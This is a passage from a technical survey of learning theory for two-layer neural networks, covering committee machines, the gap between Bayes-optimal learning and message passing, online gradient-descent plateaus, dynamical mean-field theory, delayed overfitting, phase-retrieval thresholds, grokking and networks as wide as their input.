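| Optimal | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| AMP | 1.58 | 1.99 |

The optimal learner jumps directly to perfect prediction, and it needs close to the minimum number of examples for any method. Half of the labels are 0 and a quarter each are +1 and −1, so a label carries at most 1.5 bits, and identifying 2d unknown signs takes at least 1.33d examples. Between α = 1.54 and 1.99, the examples determine the teacher, but AMP cannot find it.

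For Gaussian weights and large K the gap is much wider. Aubin and colleagues take this limit after letting d grow, so K is still tiny compared with d. The test error then depends on two numbers:

(1/π) arccos[ (2/π)(A + arcsin D) ].

D is the extra overlap of a student unit with its own teacher, beyond its overlap with the others, and A is K times that common overlap. By the time α is of order K, the student knows the teachers' sum almost perfectly. If it has not specialised, D = 0 and A = 1, and the error is arccos(2/π)/π, or 0.28. More data of this order do not lower it. (A student that had to commit itself to +1 or −1 would be wrong on about 21% of inputs.)

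A specialised solution first appears at α ≈ 7.17K and becomes optimal at α ≈ 7.65K. Solving the equations at this second point gives an optimal error that drops discontinuously from 0.28 to about 0.20. The error then decreases roughly as 1.25K/α, reaching about 0.06 at 20 examples per adjustable weight.

AMP stays at 0.28 because state evolution turns a small D into roughly 0.36(α/K)D² in the next round. At α = 10K, a chance D of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0004, then to almost zero. Only a student that started with D above about 0.4 would reach the specialised solution, and the difficulty is getting to that value without help. Aubin and colleagues show that the unspecialised solution stays stable as long as α is much smaller than K². With 100 hidden units, the optimal learner would specialise at 765 examples per dimension, whereas AMP would need on the order of 10,000. They did not calculate the exact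 point at which AMP escapes, or prove that it does so at order K². The soft committee supports this scaling, since its unspecialised state disappears at n = 4πK²d/β.

### Could another fast algorithm succeed?

The best evidence that the gap is real comes from theorems about first-order methods, which repeatedly multiply the data matrix or its transpose by their current estimates. Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, cite two proofs that AMP is optimal within this large class, which includes gradient descent. Many researchers believe that AMP is also optimal among all algorithms whose running time is polynomial in d. Aubin and colleagues add that in every Bayes-optimal model studied before theirs, no efficient method had a lower test error than AMP, even when the student network was larger than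 the teacher.

That belief has not been proved, and it has exceptions. For example, if the label is a noiseless parity of a chosen subset of the inputs, Gaussian elimination finds the subset from roughly d examples, although iterative methods of this kind fail. A complete proof for the committee machine would also be extraordinarily hard. Checking whether proposed weights reproduce all the training labels is quick, so a proof that no fast algorithm can find such weights would show that P is not equal to NP.

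Troiani and colleagues extended the analysis from committee machines to general multi-index targets, asking only when AMP does better than chance at finding the relevant directions. They call a direction trivial if a single round of AMP begins to reveal it for any α > 0, as happens with the sum of the teachers in a committee machine. An easy direction needs α above some finite threshold. AMP cannot find a hard direction, as in a parity built from the signs of several weighted sums, from any fixed multiple of d examples. But it can learn a hard direction once the student knows an easier one that the target combines with it, just as the ties reveal the difference between two teachers only after the student has learned something about their sum.

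For a committee with a fixed number of units, the obstacle is therefore the size of α, not the power of d. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that, under several assumptions, gradient descent can train a two-layer network on a broad class of such targets with nearly the smallest possible number of examples. This is compatible with the gap described here, because results of that kind concern how the number of examples grows with d, and the difference between 7.65K and K² examples per dimension does not depend on d.

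### What the optimal learner is given

The optimal student is given the teacher's architecture and the distribution its weights were drawn from, information that nobody training a real network has. The error curves are therefore a benchmark, and a practical learner may do much worse.

Changing these conditions quickly weakens the theory. If the student and teacher have different numbers of units, the replica method still works, but the proof by Aubin and colleagues does not easily extend to this case. They conjecture that extra student units would not improve on AMP's error.

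Ordinary training also minimises a loss instead of averaging over a posterior. The teacher is then not interchangeable with a trained student, so replica symmetry can fail. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) studies this case for multi-index targets. Some of its central predictions are conjectures based on a replica calculation.

Each round of AMP involves integrals over K variables, which are slow to compute beyond K = 2, and Aubin and colleagues expect the algorithm to have trouble converging when the inputs are not random. Their analysis also leaves out hidden layers whose width is a fixed fraction of d, which they considered difficult in 2018 even for the replica method.

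## The committee machine trained on a stream of fresh examples

The Bayes-optimal learner achieves the lowest possible test error for a committee machine, but people train neural networks by gradient descent. In 1995 physicists worked out how gradient descent changes a committee machine throughout training if it never uses the same example twice.

### One step per example

Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, study a soft committee machine with K units that learns from a teacher with M units. As before, the weights absorb the factor 1/√d, so weight vectors have a length of about 1. Student unit i receives the weighted sum uᵢ = wᵢ·x, and teacher unit m receives tₘ = wₘ\*·x. Each unit applies σ(z) = erf(z/√2), a smooth step from −1 to 1, and each network adds up its units' outputs.

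For every new example, the student takes one gradient step on half the squared error and then discards the example:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + (η/d) δᵢx, where δᵢ = σ′(uᵢ) × (teacher's output − student's output).

Here η is the learning rate. The number of steps equals the number of examples, n.

### From Kd weights to a few overlaps

The overlaps are Rᵢₘ = wᵢ·wₘ\* between student and teacher, Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ within the student, and Tₘₗ = wₘ\*·wₗ\* within the teacher. The values of T never change. With three units in each network, R has nine different values and Q has six, regardless of the number of inputs.

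Multiplying the update by wₘ\* shows that one step increases Rᵢₘ by (η/d)δᵢtₘ. Multiplying the new wᵢ by the new wₖ shows that Qᵢₖ increases by

(η/d)(δᵢuₖ + δₖuᵢ) + (η²/d²)δᵢδₖ(x·x).

Since x·x is a sum of d squared Gaussians, it is close to d, and the last term is about (η²/d)δᵢδₖ.

A single example therefore changes an overlap by an amount of order 1/d. Over many examples, but still far fewer than d, the overlaps hardly move while the random parts of the steps average out. One can then replace each change by its average and treat α = n/d as a continuous time:

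dRᵢₘ/dα = η E[δᵢtₘ]

dQᵢₖ/dα = η E[δᵢuₖ] + η E[δₖuᵢ] + η² E[δᵢδₖ].

These equations are useful only if the averages on the right can be computed from the overlaps alone. Fresh examples meet this condition because a new input x is independent of the current weights, so the sums uᵢ and tₘ are jointly Gaussian, with the overlaps as their covariances. If examples repeat, the weights already depend on x and the argument fails.

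For the erf activation, all the averages have explicit formulas, which appear in Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. The simplest is

E[σ(u)σ(v)] = (2/π) arcsin[ cov(u, v) / √((1 + var u)(1 + var v)) ].

Expanding half the squared difference between the two outputs then gives the test error:

(1/π) { Σᵢₖ arcsin[Qᵢₖ/√((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Qₖₖ))] + Σₘₗ arcsin[Tₘₗ/√((1 + Tₘₘ)(1 + Tₗₗ))] − 2 Σᵢₘ arcsin[Rᵢₘ/√((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Tₘₘ))] }.

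Solving the equations for the overlaps numerically and putting the results into this formula gives the whole learning curve without training a network.

Saad and Solla assumed that the random parts average out, and Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved it in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*. If training lasts for T examples per input dimension, with T fixed, the overlaps differ on average from the solution of the equations by at most a constant times 1/√d. The theorem allows noisy labels and trained output weights. It requires Gaussian inputs, fixed K, M and η, and an activation function that is bounded and has bounded first and second derivatives, so it covers erf but not ReLU. In single runs with d = 784, a four-unit teacher and students of several sizes, the test error closely followed the predicted curve.

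### A typical run

Saad and Solla's main example has K = M = 3, η = 0.1 and orthogonal teacher vectors of length 1. A student that always answered 0 would have a test error of 0.5. The trained student's test error quickly falls to about 0.02, then stays there for most of the run. During this plateau, the nine student–teacher overlaps are nearly equal, so no student unit resembles one teacher unit more than another.

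Eventually each student unit becomes more like one teacher unit and less like the other two, and the test error falls again, this time exponentially towards zero. The exponential fall requires a learning rate below about 5.4/K. A student with fewer units than its teacher goes through similar stages but ends with an error roughly proportional to the number of missing units.

### Why the student gets stuck

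For small learning rates, one can find the plateau by setting every Rᵢₘ to the same value R and every Qᵢₖ, including the squared lengths, to the same value Q. With K = M, the overlaps then stop changing at

Q = 1/(2K − 1) and R = 1/√(K(2K − 1)),

which are 0.20 and 0.26 for K = 3. Every student unit is then the same vector, R times the sum of the teacher's vectors. This is also the direction that a single large gradient step finds. The test error at this point is

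(K/π)[π/6 − K arcsin(1/(2K))],

or 0.0203 for K = 3. The student has removed 96% of its error without telling any teacher units apart.

Identical units receive identical updates, so they would stay identical for ever. Random initial weights always differ a little, however, and the fixed point is unstable to such differences. Suppose that each student unit's overlap with one particular teacher unit is larger than R by a small amount r, and its overlaps with the others are smaller by r/(K − 1). Saad and Solla show that r grows as e^(ηα/τ), where

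τ = (π/2K)(2K − 1)^(1/2)(2K + 1)^(3/2),

which approaches 2πK for large K. To first order this change leaves the test error as it was, so the learning curve looks flat while the units are already drifting apart.

For K = 3, τ is about 22, so with η = 0.1, r grows by a factor of e for every 220 examples per input dimension. Saad and Solla started their runs with overlaps below 10⁻¹², and an asymmetry of that size takes about 5,500 examples per dimension to reach 0.1. The plateau in their plots is longer than it would be in practice. Random weight vectors have overlaps of order 1/√d, so a value of 10⁻¹² would correspond to 10²⁴ inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the asymmetry reaches 0.1 after a few hundred examples per dimension.

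Since r starts at about 1/√d and grows exponentially, the plateau lasts for a time α of order log d, or about d log d examples. Rattray and Saad, in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, saw this logarithmic growth when they solved the equations with initial overlaps a thousand times smaller. The theorem by Goldt and colleagues holds for a fixed α as d grows, so it does not by itself cover the escape from a random start, which takes longer as d grows.

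### More units, longer plateaus

At a fixed small learning rate, the time constant τ is roughly proportional to K. Larger networks also need smaller learning rates, because the randomness of individual examples gives each student vector a component outside the teacher's directions. This component raises the plateau, and if η is too large, the student's vectors grow without limit. Rattray and Saad cite a calculation that the best learning rate on the plateau scales as K^(−5/3). The escape time then grows as K × K^(5/3) = K^(8/3), so doubling the number of units makes the plateau about six times as long.

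They study natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the output. Moving two nearly identical units in opposite directions hardly affects the output, so ordinary gradients in such directions are tiny, and natural gradient descent enlarges them. With the best learning rates, the time it takes to escape the plateau grows only as K², and with very small learning rates the plateau disappears.

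This version is idealised because it uses the exact matrix, which depends on the distribution of the inputs, and the K² law comes from equations that assume a symmetric start. Even so, the comparison shows that much of the delay comes from the optimiser, not from a lack of information in the examples.

### Students larger than their teacher

In *Learning with Noise and Regularizers Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla extended the equations to noisy labels and to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Goldt and colleagues used the equations to study what happens when the student has L = K − M more units than the teacher.

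Without noise, the surplus units do no lasting harm, and the test error still goes to zero. Suppose instead that the labels contain noise of variance τ² (as in earlier sections, and unrelated to the time constant above) and that all output weights stay fixed at 1. For a small learning rate, the test error then settles at

(ητ²/2π)(L + M/√3).

With a four-unit teacher, going from four student units to eight multiplies this error by 2.7. The student stops improving because each new label pushes the weights in a slightly wrong direction, and with a fixed step size these pushes never average out completely. A surplus unit behaves as if it were learning from a teacher unit whose weights are all zero. It contributes √3 times as much error as a matched unit because erf is steepest near zero, where fluctuations in the weights change the output most.

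The final weights in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) fit this description. With two teacher units and three student units, the third student unit became nearly inactive. With five student units, some surplus units formed pairs with opposite weights, so their outputs cancelled.

A smaller learning rate lowers the final error but needs more examples. Even with η = 1/K, the error rises with K before levelling off. Weight decay did not help in any of the experiments, and computing each step from a batch of examples changed the size of the error but not its dependence on K. The error rose with K in the same way when MNIST images replaced the Gaussian inputs, although the teacher still supplied the labels. When a small training set was used repeatedly, however, students with more units than the teacher did best.

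### Training the output weights as well

When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of erf networks, the effect of size reversed, and larger students ended with a lower error. In a run with two teacher units and five student units, two student units matched the first teacher unit and three matched the second. The output weights in each group added up to approximately the teacher's. For a single teacher unit with output weight 1, the final error at a small learning rate is

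ητ²/(2√3πK).

Goldt and colleagues interpret this as averaging several estimates of the same teacher unit, but the estimates are not independent because all the units see the same noisy labels. If K units with the same incoming weights share one teacher unit equally, each has an output weight of 1/K and so takes steps K times smaller. Together they behave exactly like one unit with learning rate η/K. The formula above is the error of a single matched unit at that learning rate, so in this case the larger student is more accurate because it learns more slowly.

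Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, obtained a similar benefit with fixed output weights proportional to 1/K. Every student unit then learned, and the error with noisy labels fell roughly as 1/K. However, learning also went through a plateau whose length grew in proportion to K. Without noise, the error of an oversized student approached zero as 1/α², more slowly than the exponential fall when K = M.

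The benefit is not universal either. In ReLU and linear networks with both layers trained, the final error did not change as K grew. Large erf students sometimes stayed for a long time on plateaus where their units were unevenly divided among the teacher's units.

Extra random features widen the range of functions a model can represent and, beyond the interpolation threshold, reduce the variance of its fit. Neither benefit applies to a committee student with K = M trained on a stream of fresh examples. The student can already represent its teacher exactly, so adding units does not improve its accuracy on noiseless labels, and this kind of training has no interpolation threshold.

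### What it costs to find one direction

The student on the plateau already knows the sum of the teacher's vectors, which it found quickly. With some activation functions, finding even one direction is slow. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, consider a single student unit that learns from a single teacher unit with the same activation function. Both weight vectors have length 1, and the student's is rescaled to that length after each step. If m is the cosine of the angle between them, the average squared error, apart from noise, is

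2[μ₁²(1 − m) + μ₂²(1 − m²) + μ₃²(1 − m³) + …],

where μⱼ is the Hermite coefficient of degree j, scaled as before.

A random start gives m ≈ 1/√d, where high powers of m are extremely small. The slope of the error therefore depends mainly on the lowest-degree term present, whose degree is the information exponent κ that Ben Arous and colleagues introduced. The average progress near the start is

dm/dα ≈ cηm^(κ−1), for some constant c.

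If κ = 1, m increases at a constant rate, so the student finds the direction after a number of examples proportional to d. If κ = 2, m grows exponentially, and the student needs on the order of d log d examples to find the direction.

For κ of 3 or more, progress is so slow at first that the noise in individual steps could cancel it. The noise moves m by about η√(α/d). This must not exceed the starting value of m, 1/√d, so η can be at most about 1/√α. Solving the equation for m gives an escape time α of order d^((κ−2)/2)/η. Substituting the largest allowed η gives α ≈ d^(κ−2), or n ≈ d^(κ−1). Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this many examples, up to logarithmic factors, are sufficient and necessary for this algorithm.

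| Activation | κ | Examples needed, up to constants and extra logarithms | With d = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, sigmoid, x³ | 1 | d | 1,000 |
| x² | 2 | d log d | 7,000 |
| x³ − 3x | 3 | d² | 1 million |
| x⁴ − 6x² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 1 billion |

A small change to the activation function can therefore make the task far harder. The function x³ has a linear part, which tells the student which way to turn from the first example, and subtracting 3x removes precisely that part. (For odd κ, the proof also assumes that m starts out positive. From a negative start, according to Ben Arous and colleagues, the student would quickly approach m = 0.)

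When κ is at least 2, the initial search uses almost all the examples. In simulations with d = 3,000 and the activation x³ − 3x, students had almost no correlation with the teacher for most of a run of 90 million examples. Students that started at m = 0.5 converged within 1.5 million examples.

Single-pass training needs the d² examples because it uses each one only once. Two large gradient steps on the same batch can begin to find the cubic's direction with a number of examples proportional to d. Frozen features need on the order of d³ examples for the same cubic.

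Escape from the committee machine's plateau resembles the case κ = 2, because the differences between units also start at about 1/√d and grow exponentially. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026), which extends the equations to networks as wide as their input, describes a related measure, the leap exponent, for targets with several directions. Learning one direction can make the next easier to find, and the leap exponent is the largest jump in degree along the way. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, learning x₁ reveals x₂, so each jump is only one degree.

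### Single-pass training and language models

Image classifiers are normally trained on each photograph many times, so the model only approximates their training. It is closer to the pretraining of large language models, where Zhou and colleagues note that most inputs appear only once or twice. When every example is new, the student's error on it before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test error, and memorising old examples cannot make the training error misleadingly low.

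The inputs are much less like text, because independent Gaussian coordinates contain no information about which directions matter, whereas words are strongly correlated and some are far more common than others. Zhou and colleagues cite results showing that correlations between the relevant directions can lower the effective information exponent, and that learning is also faster when the inputs vary unusually strongly along one direction. The counts in the table may therefore be too high for real data.

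The optimiser is also simpler than in language-model training, which usually averages gradients over large batches, adapts the step size for each weight and lowers the learning rate towards the end. Lowering the rate matters for the results on oversized students, because the error left by noisy labels is proportional to η. For students that match their teacher, Rattray and Saad calculate that the test error decreases as 1/α instead of levelling off if the learning rate also decreases as 1/α. With natural gradient descent, the error approaches Kτ²/(2α), where τ² is the noise variance.

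## Small networks trained repeatedly on the same examples

Saad and Solla's equations need every input to be independent of the current weights, and reusing examples breaks that independence after the first step.

When gradient descent uses all n examples at every step, the output on a training example depends on the earlier error on that example, including the noise in its label, as in Moniri and Hassani's second step on the same batch. For a step of size η, this dependence adds about η(d/n)δᵢ to the weighted sum w·xᵢ, where δᵢ is the error on example i times the unit's slope. A new example has no such term, so the gap between training and test error grows. The current overlaps are also no longer enough to predict the next step, because the extra terms depend on errors from every earlier step.

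### Dynamical mean-field theory

Dynamical mean-field theory tracks this history. Physicists developed it around 1980 for spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), it reduces the training of millions of weights to a random process for one representative neuron, in which each step depends on all the previous ones.

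The theory uses functions of two times. A correlation C(t, s) is the overlap between the weights at step t and the weights at step s. A response R(t, s) measures how much a small push to the weights at step s changes them at step t. For a network with a few hidden units, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Draw the weighted sums of a typical training example from a Gaussian distribution with correlations C, and add a memory term, which is d/n times the example's past gradients, each multiplied by the matching response.
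2. Calculate the errors that these sums produce, and average over many such examples to get the correlations and responses of the gradients.
3. Use these averages to update a typical weight. The update contains Gaussian noise, a pull towards the teacher's weight and terms that depend on the weight's own past.
4. Average over many such weights to extend C and R by one step, then repeat.

The amount of computation grows with the number of steps and hidden units, but not with n or d. Leaving out the memory term gives the test error. Michael Celentano, Chen Cheng and Andrea Montanari proved in 2021 that this description becomes exact for any fixed number of steps as n and d grow in proportion.

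### Learning first, overfitting later

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) used the theory to find out when a network learns its target and when it overfits. Their network averages the outputs of K hidden units, each multiplied by its output weight aₖ. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) trains both layers on the same noisy examples throughout, while each unit's incoming weight vector keeps a length of 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target depends on one direction of the input and has a linear part.

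They let n and d grow first, then K, while keeping n/(Kd), the number of examples per incoming weight, fixed. In their main examples this ratio is 0.3, so the network can fit all the noise. To simplify the equations, they replace the error on each example, seen as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariances. The predictions agree well with simulations of real two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

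All the output weights start at the same value a₀. The network learns features if a₀ does not depend on K, while training starts out lazy if a₀ = γ₀√K. The table gives the order of magnitude of the times at which the errors change, in units chosen so that the learning time is independent of K when a₀ is.

| Time | Feature-learning start | Lazy start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/K | little change | learns the linear part of the target |
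| 1 | learns the direction and the nonlinear part; training and test errors stay close | training error falls, test error stays flat |
| K | fits the noise; test error rises | finishes fitting the noise, if γ₀ was too small to do so earlier; test error rises |

Overfitting comes late because it requires large output weights. By a theorem of Peter Bartlett, a network of this form can fit noise of standard deviation τ only if the average size of its output weights is at least of order τ√(n/d), which here means order √K. The weights already have that size in a lazy start, but after a feature-learning start they have to grow to it, and training on noise increases them slowly. When the labels are pure noise, the weights grow roughly as t/√K, so they reach √K only when t is about K. All other quantities adjust much faster, so at each moment the errors are close to those of a network whose output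 weights are held fixed at their current size.

For a lazy start, the test error on the plateau (half the mean squared error on noisy labels) is

½(τ² + F∗² + γ₀²μ∗²),

in the notation used for random features, where F∗² is the variance of the target's nonlinear part and μ∗² is that of the activation's. The network has learned only the linear part, and the nonlinear part of its random initial output is still there. In one of Montanari and Urbani's examples, the target and the activation have the same form, with a linear part of variance 0.9 and a cubic part of variance 1/6, and τ² is 0.09. The formula then gives at least 0.128. A wide network with a feature-learning start gets down to 0.045, which is the contribution of the noise alone.

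If training continues long past time K, that advantage disappears. The output weights stop growing at about the smallest size that lets the network fit its labels, and the test error approaches the value that the lazy formula gives with this size in place of γ₀. In the example, the test error ends between about 0.13 and 0.15.

In what Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning, the cosine between each unit and the target direction falls to order 1/√K while the output weights grow to order √K. The average over units can still express the linear part of the target, because √K × 1/√K is of order 1. The cubic part depends on the cube of the cosine, so it shrinks to order √K × (1/√K)³ = 1/K.

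Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) found in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* that units in very wide networks trained on large batches of fresh examples can lose their alignment without fitting noise. In their equations, alignment changes quickly and the output weights change slowly. The equations imply that a small alignment keeps shrinking if the quadratic parts of the target and the activation have opposite signs. Many weakly aligned units with large output weights then fit the target's linear part without adding a quadratic part of the wrong sign. The test error never rises in this process because the equations follow its gradient, so a loss of alignment is not always a sign of overfitting.

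### When to stop training

For a feature-learning start, the best time to stop is after the network has learned the target, at a time of order 1, and well before time K. The exact moment matters less for wider networks. Stopping early helps less after a lazy start. If γ₀ is large enough, the network fits all its noisy labels while the test error stays flat, so stopping early would not improve its predictions.

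Montanari and Urbani prove part of this account without the Gaussian approximation. The output weights grow at most linearly in time, so the gap between test and training error is at most of order (1 + t)²/√K. Overfitting therefore cannot begin before a time of order K^(1/4), which is 10 for a network with 10,000 units. The theory predicts that it begins at around 10,000, but the numerical solutions for targets with structure were not precise enough to determine how this time scales with K.

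Because n/(Kd) is fixed, a network with twice as many units is also trained on twice as many examples. The result therefore does not show that widening a network delays overfitting on a given data set.

The data can also create a window for early stopping. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) studies a linear model with no hidden units, whose inputs vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Training learns the strong directions first, which reveals the teacher, and the weak directions later bring in amplified noise. For a teacher of intermediate strength, the (symmetrised) weight matrix has an isolated eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the teacher for a limited time, before the eigenvalue disappears into the noise. If the inputs vary nearly equally in all directions, as in Montanari and Urbani's work, the eigenvalue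 never disappears once it has emerged.

### Finding the direction behind z²

The target y = (w*·x)² has no linear part, unlike Montanari and Urbani's target. Its labels are the same for x and −x, so no function of the label is correlated with w*·x. With the cubic x₁³ − 3x₁, by contrast, some functions of the label are correlated with x₁.

This problem is known as phase retrieval. When the number of examples per dimension, n/d, is below 1/2, no method can do better than chance at finding w*, but above 1/2, efficient methods such as approximate message passing can. Chen, Shen and Xu (2026) proved in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* that message passing can even start from random weights. Each early round multiplies the overlap with w* by about √(2n/d), which exceeds 1 exactly when n/d exceeds 1/2, so on the order of log n rounds are enough. When n/d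 is above about 1.13, the method reaches any desired accuracy.

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) asked how many examples gradient descent needs. They trained one hidden unit with the GeLU activation, a smooth version of the ReLU, and used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear for larger ones. Each run started from a random weight vector w of length 1 and took up to 1,000 steps, using all the examples at every step. A run succeeded if the final cosine between w and w* was at least 0.5. They tried d = 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, with 60 runs for each combination of d and n/d.

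The success rate jumped from near zero to near one at about six examples per dimension, twelve times what the best methods need. Starting from the best spectral estimate, an eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, cut the number of examples needed about fivefold. The random start alone cannot explain the gap, because message passing also works from a random start, although it is also given the formula for the labels.

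### Negative curvature

In the first few steps, the gradient is large and the unit fits the labels as well as it can without knowing w*. The gradient then becomes small. What happens next depends on the curvature of the training loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian),

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where the number gᵢ depends on the label of example i and the unit's current output. If the curvature is negative in some direction, a small component of w along it grows exponentially, like the differences between units on the committee machine's plateau. Training can therefore find w* in about log d steps if H has a negative direction aligned with it. Without one, the unit stays where it is.

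A simplified case shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the activation is flat at zero and curves upwards there like z²/2, and the initial weights are tiny. With the Huber loss, gᵢ is then −min(yᵢ, 1). Given unlimited data, the curvature would be −0.91 along w* and −0.52 in every perpendicular direction, so w* would stand out. With limited data, chance correlations among the inputs spread the −0.52 into a wide band of eigenvalues. An eigenvector reveals w* only if its eigenvalue lies below this band, which requires about 2.1 examples per dimension according to the standard formula for such matrices.

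Spectral methods use a matrix of the same form, but the numbers gᵢ can be chosen freely to help find w*, whereas in gradient descent the loss and the activation determine them. Near the threshold of 1/2, the best choice puts enormous weight on examples with labels close to zero, whose inputs are almost perpendicular to w*. In the simplified case, gradient descent gives these examples almost no weight.

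Montanari and Wang calculated the threshold after each step by simulating the equations of dynamical mean-field theory, with 900,000 random samples per step. The table gives the thresholds in examples per dimension for two activations. The limits are extrapolations from roughly the first 25 steps.

| Activation | Before training | After 10 steps | Limit | Observed in simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
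| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 | about 6 |
| 9(1 − e^(−z²/9)) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | about 3.6 |

The threshold rises during training, so the initial fitting makes w* harder to find. Replacing GeLU with an activation that resembles the target lowers the threshold by 40%.

### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic tasks sometimes began to predict new cases correctly long after they had fitted the training data. They called this grokking. Montanari and Wang's single unit does something similar. In a run with d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the training loss soon fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the cosine with w* stayed near zero. After about 80 steps, the unit turned towards w*, and the test loss dropped to meet the training loss at about 0.6. (Neither can reach zero, because a GeLU unit cannot reproduce a square.)

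The delay depends on how negative the curvature is. With d = 5,000, the component along w* starts at about 1/√d, or 0.014. It takes almost 90 steps to reach order 1 if it grows by 5% per step, and about 300 if it grows by 1.4%. Just above the threshold the growth rate is close to zero, so the delay is long. In the experiments, the turn came after roughly 300 steps at n/d = 10 and 100 steps at n/d = 15, and it never came at n/d = 5. At n/d = 50 learning was fast and the training and test losses stayed close, because so many examples limit overfitting.

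This is a mild form of grokking, because one unit with d weights cannot memorise 17.5d labels. The networks in the original grokking experiments fitted their training data almost perfectly before they generalised.

Other solvable models produce a similar delay in different ways. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) give a classifier one weak feature that determines the label and d features of pure noise. The noise features fit most of the training labels first. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, they can account for about 90% of the variation in the labels, which leaves a tenth of the error to drive learning of the useful feature. The useful feature's weight is also a product of two trained numbers, so it grows slowly at first. Weight decay is not necessary, and too much of it prevents the model from reaching the target accuracy. In *To Grok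 Grokking* (2026), which studies ridge regression with far more weights than examples, weight decay is crucial to the late improvement. A late drop in test error is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

### What is proved about the threshold

Montanari and Wang prove that, as n and d grow in proportion, the weights remain uncorrelated with w* after any fixed number of steps. They also prove that for each step t there is a threshold for n/d above which the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is correlated with w*. Below that threshold, none of the Hessian's lowest eigenvectors is correlated with w*.

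The proof is difficult because the weights, and hence the numbers gᵢ, depend on the same inputs that appear in H. But each step of gradient descent uses only a few linear combinations of the inputs. Given the path of gradient descent, the data matrix can therefore be written as a low-rank matrix plus a matrix of fresh Gaussian numbers. The Gaussian matrix determines the band of eigenvalues, and the low-rank matrix can add only a few isolated eigenvalues, whose locations can be computed from a small matrix.

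The theorems assume Gaussian inputs and a loss slightly smoother than the Huber loss. The version for large t also assumes that the mean-field equations converge.

The effect on training itself is an inference, because escaping along the negative direction takes about log d steps and the theorems cover only numbers of steps that stay fixed as d grows. The predicted and observed thresholds match closely for two activations, which is good evidence for this inference. Stefano Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had proposed a related explanation for phase retrieval in 2020, using non-rigorous methods from physics.

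The theorems also apply to targets with several directions. For a committee machine with two teacher units, specialisation depends on whether the Hessian has a negative direction aligned with the difference between the teacher units' weight vectors.

The theory covers hidden layers with either one unit or a very large number K of units, where K goes to infinity only after n and d do. Layers of intermediate size have been studied only in simulations. With five GeLU units, the threshold for z² fell from 6 to about 3.5 examples per dimension. When the number of units grew in proportion to d, from 4 at d = 400 to 12 at d = 1,200, the threshold rose slightly. Montanari and Wang could not run simulations large enough to tell whether adding units would keep lowering it.

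## Networks as wide as their input

Many layers in practical networks have about as many units as inputs, and neither of the two simple models describes such a layer. A committee machine with a few units depends on its input only through a few directions, so it can express too little. Random features can express more, but they do not adapt to the task. Letting the number of units K and the input dimension d grow together, with K/d fixed, avoids both problems, but the method that solved the committee machine then no longer works. A thousand student units and a thousand teacher units have a million overlaps. Most of these are of order 1/√d, which is too small to matter individually, but their combined effect can matter.

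### Why n must grow as d²

A network with d = 150 inputs and K = 75 hidden units has 11,250 incoming weights. The function it computes, written as a polynomial, has a linear part with 150 coefficients, a quadratic part with 11,325, a cubic part with 573,800, and so on. All these coefficients depend on the same 11,250 weights, but a learner can use this only if it can recover the weights.

With n proportional to d, there is far too little data for this. Hugo Cui and colleagues calculated in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) that even the Bayes-optimal learner then does no better than well-tuned linear or kernel regression. In their experiments with about d² samples, the networks' test error fell towards zero, while kernel methods learned only a quadratic approximation. They could not calculate the learning curve for n of order d², because the form of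 Gaussian equivalence they relied on no longer holds, and left it as an open problem.

### Quadratic units

The first solution was for the activation z². Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, consider a teacher that averages the squares of its K weighted sums:

y = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ\*·x/√d)² = xᵀSx/d, where S = (1/K) Σₖ wₖ\*wₖ\*ᵀ.

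The labels depend on the weights only through the d × d matrix S, and many sets of weights give the same S. For example, replacing w₁\* and w₂\* with (w₁\* + w₂\*)/√2 and (w₁\* − w₂\*)/√2 leaves the sum of the two squares unchanged for every input. Any other rotation that mixes the units also leaves S unchanged. The student can therefore learn the function perfectly, but it cannot recover the individual weight vectors from any amount of data, so specialisation is impossible.

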